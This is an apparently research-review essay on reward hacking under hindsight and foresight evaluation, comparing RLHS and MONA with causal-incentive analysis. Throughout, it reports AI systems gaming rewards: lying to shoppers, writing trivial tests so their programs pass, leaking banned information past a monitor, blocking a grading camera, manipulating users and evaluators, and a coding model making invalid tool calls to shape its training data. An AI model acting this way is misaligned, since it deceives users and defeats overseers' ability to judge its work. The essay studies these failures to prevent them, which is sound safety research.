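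Simulating what people do may be harder than judging what they would do. *Bias Cascade* (2026) compares the two using a score equal to the share of effects a model gets in the right direction minus the share it gets backwards. GLM-5.3, the best model tested, scored 0.847 when it judged the direction of known effects on human behaviour, but 0.453 when it had to produce the same kind of effects by playing the people involved. All the models scored lower when simulating. RLHS relies on a simulation of what the customer decides to buy, so a world model with perfect product knowledge could still show the evaluator the wrong purchase.

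Developers could instead ask real users for feedback again after some time, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends. Han and colleagues, who trained a chatbot on users' heart reactions, suggest retention, engagement and trust as targets for later work. These signals would come from real people, but customers can keep returning to a chatbot that gives them bad advice, so developers would still need to check whether the advice was right.

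### Effects outside the training task

Training on shopping advice also changed how the models did on general tests of truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, which pairs a true and a false answer to questions that models often get wrong, Liang and colleagues found that training with immediate feedback made the model less accurate than the original, while training with hindsight made it more accurate. They also used HaluEval, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a text contains hallucinated, or invented, content.

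| Llama-3-8B | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 57% | 58% | 58% |
| After immediate feedback | 50% | 57% | 51% |
| After hindsight simulation | 58% | 62% | 60% |

Much of the gap between the two methods arises because immediate feedback made the model worse. The hindsight model beats the immediate-feedback model by eight points in question answering and nine in summaries, but it beats the original model by only one point and two points on those tasks. Dialogue is the only task where most of the gap comes from the hindsight model improving on the original. The hindsight model also detects invented content poorly, scoring 58% to 62%.

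TrustLLM is a broader set of tests covering truthfulness, privacy and other aspects of trustworthiness. One test asks whether certain uses of personal information are acceptable, such as a search website collecting social security numbers to rank its results. The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the reference answers. The original Llama-3-8B scored 0.615, compared with 0.603 after training with immediate feedback, 0.664 after training with hindsight feedback, and 0.634 for GPT-4. Televisions have little to do with privacy, so the gain suggests that hindsight training affected more than product descriptions. But the researchers report only one score for each model, and some of this small difference could be due to chance.

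Later work by some of the same researchers supports their account of the problem more than it tests their remedy. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit, which is statements made without regard to whether they are true. It measures bullshit in the shopping scenarios, in political questions and in 2,400 new scenarios involving 100 AI assistants. Training with RLHF made models significantly more indifferent to truth. Prompting them to reason in writing before answering also increased some kinds of bullshit, notably empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements). No independent group seems to have repeated the full RLHS experiment, so the evidence for the remedy comes mainly from the researchers who proposed it.

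### Whether the chatbot has a reason to distort the outcome

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model may be inaccurate, but its inaccuracies don't depend on what the chatbot writes, so the chatbot has "no incentive to manipulate them". The developer ensures this by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. A false claim by the chatbot that a 4K television has 8K resolution can therefore convince a customer without misleading the world model.

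The chatbot can still influence which television the customer buys, and that choice determines which outcome the world model generates. This is why the customer's state of mind z remains inside EU(s, z) in the formula for the hindsight value. An adviser is supposed to influence the customer's choice, and if the world model is accurate, the chatbot gains by using that influence well. If the world model is sometimes wrong, the chatbot may gain by steering customers towards televisions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

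Suppose that no television in the shop has 8K resolution, and that the world model wrongly reports 8K for an unsuitable set with probability e. If the chatbot talks the customer into buying the set, the average simulated utility is:

e × 1 + (1 − e) × (−1) = 2e − 1

Honest advice leads to no purchase and gives 0. With an error rate of 10%, deception gives −0.8, so honesty is a much better policy. Deception is better only if the error rate is above 50%. This may be why a small and inaccurate world model worked almost as well as a large one.

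A low average error rate is not enough, however, if the errors form a pattern. Suppose the world model is right about most televisions but wrongly reports 8K for 70% of the unsuitable sets that cost more than $1,800. Recommending those sets would then earn 0.4 on average, and training would reinforce it. Liang and colleagues are right that the chatbot can't create errors in the world model, but it can still benefit from them without knowing that they are errors.

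The chatbot can also influence the evaluator, who sees both the outcome and the conversation when rating the service. It could get a better rating after a failed purchase by being charming, or by warning that specifications sometimes vary. Liang and colleagues say on their project page that an AI system can raise its reward by manipulating an evaluator's beliefs or emotions. With hindsight, the evaluator doesn't have to predict the outcome, but the conversation can still affect whom they blame for it.

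Liang and colleagues expect RLHS to improve as world models become more capable, and they add that these models need not be aligned with human wishes. Hiding the conversation prevents the chatbot from influencing the simulation, but it doesn't help if the world model itself tends to favour certain outcomes. This is more of a concern when one model is both chatbot and simulator, since it could overrate the same products in both roles. The experiment with Llama-2-7B found no serious problem of this kind, but that model is small and simulated very simple outcomes.

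### Outcomes that the advice cannot change

The outcomes are simple partly because the researchers settle the facts before the conversation begins. What the chatbot writes doesn't affect a television's resolution, the freshness of a restaurant's fish or the certificate that comes with a course. The chatbot can affect which option the customer gets, but it can't change how good any option is. The outcomes therefore work like revealed facts, even though a model generates them. The experiments show that judges who learn the relevant facts stop rewarding lies about them, but provide little evidence about how a system would behave if it could earn a better grade by changing later events.

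This is clearest in the first full version of the paper, from January 2025, where Liang and colleagues write that after a purchase the system provides "ground truth information about the outcome", and call what the customer then observes "revealed product features". In the June 2025 version, a world model simulates the outcome instead, but the main results are the same, −0.71 and +0.18. Both descriptions would fit a world model that has the product list in its prompt. Such a model would mostly be looking up the answer, which is much easier than predicting what will happen to a customer.

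An experiment to test influence over events would need outcomes that the chatbot's output can change. For example, the chatbot could talk a disappointed buyer out of returning a television, or its recommendations might send so many diners to one restaurant that the food gets worse. *MONA* uses approval given in advance, so it doesn't grade by such consequences at all.

RLHS's main safeguard, a world model that doesn't use what the chatbot writes, would be difficult to keep in an experiment like this. It works in RLHS only because the chatbot's words don't affect what the television can do. When an output causes the outcome, the simulation has to include that output. For instance, a world model without access to the order-numbering code could not account for the order field's upper limit.

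*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes a system in which the simulator does read the output. AI agents write solutions to research tasks, and running these solutions is expensive. A language model built on the same base model as the agent therefore reads each solution and predicts the result of running it. Training compares the predicted score of an attempt, r̂ᵢ, with the average for a group of n attempts:

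Aᵢ = r̂ᵢ − (1/n) Σ r̂ⱼ

If the group's average is 0.5 and the world model predicts 0.8 for one attempt, training reinforces that attempt with a signal of +0.3, even if running the solution would have produced only 0.4. The paper acknowledges that predicted results can differ from real ones. The differences can depend on how the agent writes, so an agent might learn to add comments that make weak code look promising. RLHS prevents this kind of influence by hiding the conversation.

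Running the code avoids this problem where developers have the resources to do it. Liang and colleagues give the example of a program that fits a curve perfectly to the available data but predicts new data badly. A judge who saw only the perfect fit might prefer that program, but testing it on new data would expose the fault. The test result depends on what the program does, so a persuasive comment in the code can't change it.

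*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests how well agents handle needs that users leave unstated. Its world model checks whether each of the agent's actions is possible, updates the simulated surroundings and returns a result in the format that the scenario specifies. It has no access to the scoring rules and does not reason about what the user wants. Actions can have lasting effects, so a device that the agent sets to Do Not Disturb is still in that mode when the agent checks it later. But the world model can produce only the effects written into the scenario.

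## Why a later grade can pay a system to influence events

RLHS can leave the conversation out of its world model's input because the chatbot's words don't change the televisions. When an output does change what happens next, a designer needs to know which later events the system could benefit from influencing. A causal influence diagram helps the designer work this out by showing a decision, the things it can affect and the resulting score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines these diagrams precisely and proves when they allow a control incentive.

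### Drawing what a grade depends on

Researchers usually draw the decision as a square, the score as a diamond and everything else as circles. An arrow from one item to another means the first can affect the second. Arrows into the decision show what the system knows when it decides.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the marks. Illness also affects attendance, but the decision doesn't affect illness. Nor does it affect the reviews of the lecturer's latest research paper, which have no effect on the marks. So the lecturer has a control incentive over attendance, but not over illness or the reviews. A control incentive requires both a reason to want the variable changed and a decision that can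 change it.

The formal test compares two scores. Let U be the score, X the variable in question and d an alternative decision. X_d is the value X would take under d. There is a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

E[U with X replaced by X_d] ≠ E[U]

where E is the average given what the agent knows. Suppose the lecturer does best by keeping the lecture offline, and the average mark is then 70. If attendance fell to what an online lecture would produce, but the lecture stayed offline, the average would be 60. The two numbers differ, so there is a control incentive over attendance. The same test gives no difference for illness, which is the same whatever the lecturer decides.

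Everitt and colleagues proved that one can rule out a control incentive from the diagram, without knowing the numbers. A control incentive over X is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and from X to the score. If such a chain exists, at least some sets of numbers produce the incentive.

Consider an assistant that advises a small firm on accounting software. If a judge grades the advice on the same day, the diagram has two chains:

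advice → judge's impression → grade

advice → firm's choice → the year's events

The second chain does not lead to the grade, so the assistant has no control incentive over the firm's choice or the year that follows. It does have a control incentive over the judge's impression, including what the judge expects to happen. Under RLHF, this incentive led a chatbot to make false claims about 8K televisions.

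Now suppose that the judge gives the grade a year later. This moves the evaluation date, the last moment whose events can still change the grade, and joins the chains:

advice → firm's choice → the year's events → records → later judge's opinion → grade

The assistant might now gain by controlling anything that happens between its advice and the grade. It may also have shortcuts, such as influencing the records directly if it writes some of them.

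### The argument and its limits

The case that hindsight evaluation brings back a reason to influence the future has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A grade reflects a consequence only if the grade depends on it.
2. If the output can change that consequence, controlling it can raise the grade.
3. So grading on a changeable consequence creates a control incentive over it.

The first premise is hard to deny. If the failure of the online shop couldn't change the mark for the order-numbering code, waiting eight months to give the mark would achieve nothing. But the mark can depend only partly on outcomes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes a range of approval signals whose protection may weaken as they depend more on outcomes, until they amount to ordinary RL.

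The second premise needs more care, because an arrow shows only that one thing can affect another. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent already receiving the maximum reward in every situation would gain nothing by tampering with its reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. In hindsight evaluation, however, the designer usually creates one. The later grade is meant to give better marks for better consequences, and it is useful for training only if different outputs lead to different consequences. When both conditions hold, the system can gain by influencing those consequences.

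Even if influencing events would raise a system's score, the system may never try to do it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three situations. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learning method would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system does it. For example, a news recommender that has to predict clicks would do better if its less predictable readers left. This incentive stays hidden if the learning method never connects today's recommendations with tomorrow's readership. Even a method that does connect them may fail to learn which articles drive those readers away.

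A later grade also has to reach the system to act as an incentive. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that an incentive has no effect on an agent's behaviour if it stays outside the agent's decision problem. If a company records how its advice turned out but never uses the results to train or select models, the later grade measures the advice without giving the system an incentive.

The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is. The arrows are the same whether a system has a slight chance of improving its rating or complete control over it. Whoever draws the diagram must know what affects what, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method struggles when those relationships change over time. This is a weakness for a grade that stays open for a year, because the firm may hire an accountant or give the assistant access to its books during that time.

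### Where the argument applies

The argument mostly doesn't apply to re-grading, because the grade doesn't depend on any later event. The system can still gain by impressing the judge, though bad work is less likely to impress a better-informed one. This changes if the judge's new knowledge comes from the output itself. For example, if the specialist who rereads the order-numbering code learned about the database from notes the assistant wrote, the assistant can influence the grade through those notes.

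The second premise does not hold for revealed facts. The system cannot change a television's resolution, just as it cannot change the students' illness in the lecture example, so it has no control incentive over it. But the system may be able to control which fact matters and whether anyone discovers it, as in the shopping experiments of Liang and colleagues.

Real effects meet both premises. If the assistant's advice can help the firm succeed, and the grade depends on that success, the assistant has a control incentive over it. The designer mostly wanted this. But the same causal path also runs through the firm's freedom to switch software and the reports it reads, so the assistant has an incentive to control those too.

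When the grade depends on simulated events, the system has an incentive to influence the simulated firm and nothing to gain during training by interfering with a real one. But training reinforces whatever worked on the simulated firm, and the finished system then advises real firms. A habit of making customers dependent would carry over even if no real customer had ever affected a grade. *MONA* raises a related objection to hindsight feedback, having found that reward hacking returned when a frozen copy of a model played out the next step. Real events can also affect grades again if developers retrain the simulator on records of what firms did after taking the assistant's advice.

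### Five routes to a better grade

An output can influence its later grade through its effects on the world, the user's choices, the judge, the records the judge reads, and later outputs of the same system.

The clearest cases of influence through the world are predictions that change what they predict. If a video service predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, the person is more likely to watch it. A prediction that a road will be quiet can fill it with drivers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, divide the error of a new model into two parts:

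total error = error under present conditions + (error under the conditions the model creates − error under present conditions)

Reducing the first part is learning, and reducing the second is steering. Suppose one model forecasts what firms will spend on software with an error of 10 and changes nothing. A second model would have an error of 12 under present conditions, but its recommendations push firms towards the same few packages, which makes their spending easier to forecast. Its error under the new conditions is 7, so its total is 12 + (7 − 12) = 7. The second model gets the better score in hindsight, although it would be less accurate under the original conditions. A score that records only the total doesn't show how much of the result came from learning and how much from steering.

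In the 1950s the economists Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can come true even though publishing it changes the outcome, provided that the outcome responds without sudden jumps. There may be more than one such forecast. If predicting a bank's collapse would cause a run and predicting its survival would prevent one, either prediction would come true, and a forecaster rewarded for accuracy would have no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank.

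A system can also improve its later grade by influencing the user's choices, and one experiment shows that training can produce this behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In some conversations, the user was unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking for the first time. The user then decided, and the outcome affected the ratings in the rest of the conversation. The researchers had set up the simulation so that users who chose the harmful action had a good experience. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users chose the harmful action.

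Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, so the result doesn't indicate how often real ratings would have this effect. It is better evidence of how little is needed to produce it. The model had already had safety training, and the method only sampled the model's own answers and reinforced the ones users liked. Across their experiments, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Nobody told the model to influence decisions, and it could have learned to do so without planning to.

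Another of their experiments shows that waiting to collect ratings would fix only part of the problem. A chatbot tried to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Trained on immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A rating collected after the travel date would catch this lie, because the traveller would arrive without a ticket. But the chatbot also learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A later rating would miss this, because someone who stays at home never discovers that the booking failed.

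A system can also influence whoever or whatever grades it. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues analyse a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly starts by rewarding rocks, and the user corrects it if the agent comes past. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. Its best plan is to set both rewards to +1, avoid the user and collect everything. A human judge has no such switches, but an assistant that works with a firm for a year has plenty of time to win the firm's trust and lower its expectations. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls grading by a person's final preferences a "carte blanche for influence incentives", because the system may have changed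 those preferences.

Even an honest judge will give the wrong grade if the records are false. In a second version of the grid, the reward program receives only a camera view of the four squares next to the agent, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to the lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering the view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. This example is hypothetical, but Cursor's coding model did something similar in a live product. It deliberately made invalid tool calls, which kept likely failures out of Cursor's training data.

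The last way a system can raise its grade by influencing events is through its own later outputs. The definition of a control incentive covers a single decision, so for an assistant that gives advice every week, the diagram has to treat later advice as ordinary events that follow a fixed policy. This week's advice can then raise the grade by making next week's task easier. For example, an assistant might recommend a system that it knows how to operate well, even if the firm's staff don't.

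Krueger and colleagues tested whether learning methods learn to use this kind of link when the designers want them to ignore it. In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was 0. But guessing more than 0.5 for one of them removed the variation in the other at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next prediction easier. Under ordinary training, the program did not learn to make this trade. They then added population-based training, which runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the resulting programs made the worse guess to get the easier task.

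In another test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting gave it more reward immediately, while cooperating helped its future self. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should always have defected, but some learning methods still led it to cooperate. The researchers chose tiny artificial problems for both tests so that a method able to find the incentive would act on it. The result for population-based training still matters for hindsight evaluation, because a developer might train each version of an assistant on same-day grades and then keep the versions whose customers were doing best a year later. That selection would use the later results even though no single training update would.

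### Influence that helps

Some influence is desirable, because good advice works by changing what people do. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works well, drivers brake and the collisions it predicted don't happen. Carroll and colleagues mention tutors and therapy chatbots, whose main value may be that they change the people who use them. Removing a system's incentive to change someone's views is also different from rewarding it for keeping those views fixed, which would discourage it from offering good arguments.

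A later grade can even reduce harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that shows clickbait because it earns clicks today. If users lose trust in the recommendations and click less in the following weeks, a grade that covers those weeks will count against clickbait. Flattering advice has the same weakness because it benefits the adviser before the harm appears.

The harm comes from gaps between the grade and the real benefit:

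grade = benefit + (grade − benefit)

A system can raise its grade by increasing the benefit, as the designer wants, or by widening the gap between the grade and the benefit. Finding a control incentive doesn't show which of these the system will do, because the same arrows in the causal diagram lead to the grade in both cases. Hindsight evaluation closes the gap caused by false expectations, but it gives other gaps more time to grow.

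These gaps are most dangerous where designers struggle to specify a good result and a system can easily produce a bad one. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call parts of the world with both properties "delicate", and give a person's political beliefs as a possible example. There may be no acceptable way to rank those beliefs, or designers may not trust themselves to write the ranking down. A poor ranking gives a capable system an incentive to push people towards the wrong beliefs.

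Removing the control incentive wouldn't always prevent the harm, because a system can affect something without having any incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues compare a delicate but stable thing to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right places but stays shut under careless or rough handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them from many directions. If so, removing the incentive would prevent much of the harm. But a system's side effects could still harm something that accidental pressure easily damages, such as a small firm's cash flow.

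### An invented example: choosing accounting software

Suppose an assistant recommends accounting software to a small firm, and training can reinforce one of three kinds of advice. Plain advice describes the packages accurately, including the work of setting them up. Flattering advice praises the package the firm's owner already likes. Lock-in advice recommends a package whose records are hard to move elsewhere. After giving this advice, the assistant writes the firm's monthly progress reports, emphasizing completed tasks and leaving out wasted hours. The scores below are made up and run from 0 to 10.

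| Advice | Same-day rating | Real benefit after a year | Firm's rating after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Flattering | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Lock-in | 7 | 4 | 9 |

The flattering advice gets the highest same-day rating, though it helps the firm least. Waiting a year corrects that mistake, because by then the owner has used the software and the rating for the flattering advice has fallen from 9 to 3. But the firm's later rating is highest for the lock-in advice, which provides only half the benefit of the plain advice. The plain advice scores highest only when the grade is based on the real benefit.

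The firm's later rating equals the real benefit for plain advice, but exceeds it by 1 point for flattering advice and by 5 for lock-in advice. Lock-in advice gains these 5 points in two ways that weren't available on the first day. Leaving has become expensive, which affects the user's choices, and the owner judges the year partly from the assistant's own reports.

A developer who suspected this might combine the later rating with an estimate of the real benefit. If w is the weight on the rating, between 0 and 1, the grade is

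(1 − w) × benefit + w × rating

Plain advice gets 8 whatever the weight, because both of its scores are 8. Flattering advice gets 2(1 − w) + 3w, or 2 + w, which never rises above 3. Lock-in advice gets 4(1 − w) + 9w, or 4 + 5w, so it scores highest when w is above 0.8.

With a lock-in rating of 9, the developer could put most of the weight on the rating without selecting the lock-in advice, but the threshold depends on how far the assistant can raise that rating. If better-written reports raised it to 10, the advice's grade would be 4 + 6w, which would be the highest at any weight above about 0.67. A more capable assistant might also find strategies that aren't in the table.

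The calculation also assumes the developer can measure the benefit accurately. Suppose the developer sets w at 0.7, which should be safe. But half of the benefit estimate comes from the same monthly reports and is inflated as much as the rating. The lock-in advice then has an estimated benefit of 6.5 instead of 4, and its grade is 0.3 × 6.5 + 0.7 × 9 = 8.25, which is higher than the grade for the plain advice. The firm's bank statements would be a better source, because the assistant doesn't write them.

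## Approval in advance compared with approval after the outcome

The accounting assistant can't write the firm's bank statements, but a grade based on them would still give it a reason to influence the firm for a year. A developer could instead grade the advice before the firm acts on it, so that nothing the assistant does later can change the grade. It is hard to make such a grade take the long term into account. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to do this. Training optimizes each step alone, and an overseer grades each step by forecasting how useful it will be in the long term. The overseer can be a person, a team or another model.

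MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI can get a high score only by combining two or more steps. For example, the accounting assistant might recommend software that only it can operate, then months later write reports that hide the cost. Single-step reward hacking takes one undesired action, such as telling a shopper that a 4K television has 8K resolution.

Multi-step hacks tend to be harder to catch because early steps can undermine the checks on later ones, and a long plan can lead to situations no overseer has seen before. The DeepMind researchers try to stop training from rewarding plans that overseers don't understand, rather than help overseers recognize more kinds of bad behaviour. This should work even when nobody would have noticed the hack.

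### The objective and its theorem

Ordinary RL favours an action partly for the later rewards it leads to. MONA drops those rewards and adds a forecast, so the action at step i has to maximize

rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ

Here rᵢᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᵢᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In practice, a single rating can cover both. The overseer may spend weeks on the estimate, commission research or listen to the agent's explanation, but the approval must not depend on observing the action's consequences.

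Theorem 3.1 in *MONA* concerns control incentives, which require a chain of arrows from the decision through a variable to the score. Under ordinary RL the chain is:

action → immediate state → later states → later rewards

The later rewards count towards the score, so the agent has a control incentive over everything in the chain. Under MONA the chain is shorter:

action → immediate state → immediate reward and approval

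The later states and rewards still exist, but they don't affect the score for this action. The agent therefore has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval.

The proof relies on the approval not being affected by later states. If the overseer waits to see a later state before approving the action, that state can affect the approval, so the agent has an incentive to control it. Even when the overseer gives approval in advance, the agent can gain by persuading the overseer that an action will turn out well.

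The theorem also covers only what training rewards. A trained system might still pursue a multi-step hack because of a goal it acquired in some other way. It might also start one by accident if the first step wins approval for other reasons. The researchers consider such accidents much less dangerous than a training process that searches for hacks.

### Tests, loans and a camera

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings designed to make multi-step hacks easy to observe. Both methods received the same feedback, but only ordinary RL let rewards for later steps reinforce earlier ones.

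In a programming task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. The program earned a reward for the share of tests it passed, and the rating of the tests carried a tenth of the weight.

Suppose that thorough tests and trivial tests both get a rating of 0.9. The model's program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones. Ignoring some small penalties, the total rewards are:

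Thorough tests: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.69

Trivial tests: 0.1 × 0.9 + 1 = 1.09

Ordinary RL therefore favours trivial tests. MONA scores the test-writing step at 0.09 in both cases, so the model gains nothing by making its later task easier.

The researchers ran each method ten times, and the models behaved much as this calculation suggests. On a list-sorting problem, the model trained with ordinary RL wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged. Ordinary RL produced higher measured rewards than MONA, but its programs did worse on good tests that the researchers had kept back.

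MONA removed the reason to write trivial tests without adding any reason to write thorough ones. It probably succeeded here partly because the model already wrote mostly correct, if rather narrow, tests before any of this training.

In a lending task, the same kind of model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that relied on cash flow would average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used nationality could reach 1.

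Over five runs of each method, ordinary RL scored above the maximum for a fair agent, and MONA scored roughly at that maximum. Changing only the nationality on each application sharply lowered the ordinary RL agent's score, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. MONA's score hardly changed.

A monitor penalized summaries that discussed nationality, but it found almost nothing to penalize under either method. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that the monitor rewarded such summaries, and the results were much the same. The monitor's feedback therefore seems to have contributed little. The summaries were protected because the reward for the loan decision never reached the step in which the model wrote them.

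The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. The researchers calculated the approval from the prospects of an ideal agent that pushes in only one box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reanalysed the released results, in which ordinary RL ended with a hacking rate of 91.5%, while MONA ended with no hacking and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

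MONA also worked when the researchers started training from an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the trick, so MONA can remove a hack as well as keep agents from discovering one. Without the approval, the agent had to optimize over more steps before it could do the task at all. A short-sighted agent therefore needs the approval to be competent, and its short-sightedness prevents the hack.

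Another experiment was inconclusive. The researchers expected two agents bidding in a series of auctions to collude under ordinary RL but not under MONA. The agents tried several ways of colluding but didn't settle on any of them under either method.

### Approval from a simulated decision

MONA's overseer has to forecast outcomes, which is difficult. In the lending task, letting a model play out the next step to see what happens instead brought back the reward hacking.

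In the main experiment, a language model rated each summary without seeing any loan decision. In the new experiment, a frozen model, which training did not change, used each summary to make a loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, because rewards for the agent's own later decisions did not affect how it learned to write summaries.

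Freezing the second model looks like a safeguard, since the agent can't work out a shared plan with a partner that never learns. But the agent could still learn how the frozen model tended to react. It soon passed on information that it should have left out, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality. With the language model's rating as the approval, they did not. The chain of arrows had become:

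summary → frozen model's decision → score → approval

The summary could now earn approval through its effect on the decision, which is the path that MONA should have closed.

The researchers built the data so that using nationality raised the score, and playing out the decision carried this flaw back to the summary. The frozen model therefore did not create the bad incentive by itself. If the score had penalized the use of nationality, leaking it in the summary would not have helped. The experiment shows that approval based on outcomes inherits the faults of whatever measures them, but not that such approval always leads to hacking.

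It is also not entirely clear that this was a multi-step hack. The main text of *MONA* presents it as one because the leak earns reward only through the decision that follows. An appendix describes something similar under ordinary RL. Early in training, the agent exploited the way an untrained model makes decisions, and only later learned to coordinate its own summary and decision. The appendix calls the early strategy "single-step". The label matters little for hindsight evaluation, since in both cases the leak earned reward through a later event.

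The lending task shows that a developer who optimizes one step at a time can still lose the protection this provides just by changing where the approval comes from. The task has only two steps and a deliberate bias, so we can't tell from the result how often the problem would arise elsewhere.

### Six ways to construct approval

*MONA* describes six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. The table applies them to the loan summary.

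| Source of approval | How it would work for a loan summary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's forecast of their own next steps | The overseer considers whether the summary would help them decide the loan | It excludes any plan that the overseer couldn't complete |
| The overseer's forecast of the action's value | The overseer estimates how useful the summary will be if the agent continues, without seeing it continue | The overseer can misjudge or be too easily impressed |
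| A stronger forecaster | A research team or a prediction market, where people bet on results, forecasts the score | The forecaster may foresee a hack and not report it |
| A simulation in which the overseer continues | The overseer decides the loan in a simulator, and the score becomes the approval | The summary can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| A simulation in which the agent continues | The agent decides the loan in a simulator, and the overseer judges the result | The incentives are close to those of ordinary RL |
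| A replay of reality | The overseer waits for the real result and works backwards | It amounts to ordinary RL |

The three kinds of forecast are foresight evaluation, and the others are hindsight evaluation. The researchers expect that an overseer's forecast of the action's value will often be the best choice, because people can usually recognize a useful step even when they couldn't have planned it or carried out the rest.

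Foresight can also let hacks through when it comes from a prediction market. A trader might notice the hidden nationality in a summary, realize that it will lead to a high score, and bet on it. The market price would then rise without the overseer learning why. A reward model trained on past outcomes, such as the one that learned from citations, may likewise favour whatever has led to high scores before, including exploits that people would reject.

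The frozen-model experiment belongs with simulations in which the overseer continues, because the frozen model plays the overseer. RLHS is closest to the same group, but it hides the conversation from its world model, which removes one route an agent could exploit.

Letting the agent itself continue in a simulator, instead of replaying reality, prevents it from learning to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. Without this advantage, developers might as well use ordinary RL inside the simulator.

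Real hindsight, such as the sales model's use of later purchases, is at the unsafe end of the scale. Revealed facts are harder to place, because the scale measures how much approval depends on what the agent achieves.

So far, experiments have tested only parts of this range. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, an independent study from 2026, replaced the exact approval in the gridworld with the estimates of two simple trained models:

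approval = estimated chance of intended behaviour − estimated chance of hacking

The best version never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. With more training, the agent might have become competent or started blocking the camera.

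The study also reran the simpler gridworld method and found the same contrast between ordinary RL and MONA in the released data. It did not test approval based on simulated outcomes or repeat the experiments with language models. The original experiment therefore still seems to be the only evidence that hacking returns with a frozen model, which is the result that matters most for hindsight evaluation.

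### Sycophancy and multi-step plans

Liang and colleagues replace the evaluator's predictions with simulated outcomes. The DeepMind researchers recommend nearly the opposite. They would base approval on the evaluator's predictions, not on outcomes.

The two approaches are mostly meant to prevent different failures. Advice on a television is a single step, and the false claim about 8K resolution persuades the customer immediately. If the customer supplied the approval, MONA would be much the same as training on immediate ratings and would reward the lie. Theorem 3.1 doesn't rule this out, because the agent keeps its incentive to control the approval. *MONA* acknowledges that the method cannot solve sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

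RLHS could fail just as badly on the lending task. Suppose an evaluator mistook a biased lending decision for a correct one and rated a summary highly because it had led to that decision. Training would then reinforce summaries that revealed nationality, as it did with the frozen model, even though the evaluator knew the outcome.

The DeepMind researchers describe RLHS as a way to address a single-step hack. They argue that for future superhuman systems it would be safer to use foresight and deal with single-step hacks by other means. One such means is scalable oversight, which tries to help people judge work they couldn't assess unaided, for instance by giving them AI assistants. They also argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect, and that developers can make steps small enough for overseers to evaluate accurately.

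However, a hack can fit inside a small step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. MONA doesn't remove the incentive for this, because it happens entirely within the second step, but a penalty for long programs discouraged it. Smaller steps also wouldn't have helped the simulated shoppers in RLHS, who lacked the facts to judge even a single piece of advice.

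Where the missing facts already exist, developers may not have to choose between the methods. An overseer who read the product list before rating the chatbot's advice would reject the false claim in advance, without watching a purchase or rewarding the chatbot for later events. This should capture much of the benefit that RLHS gets from simulation in the shopping task. It would help less with the order-numbering code, because nobody yet knows what faults will appear in eight months.

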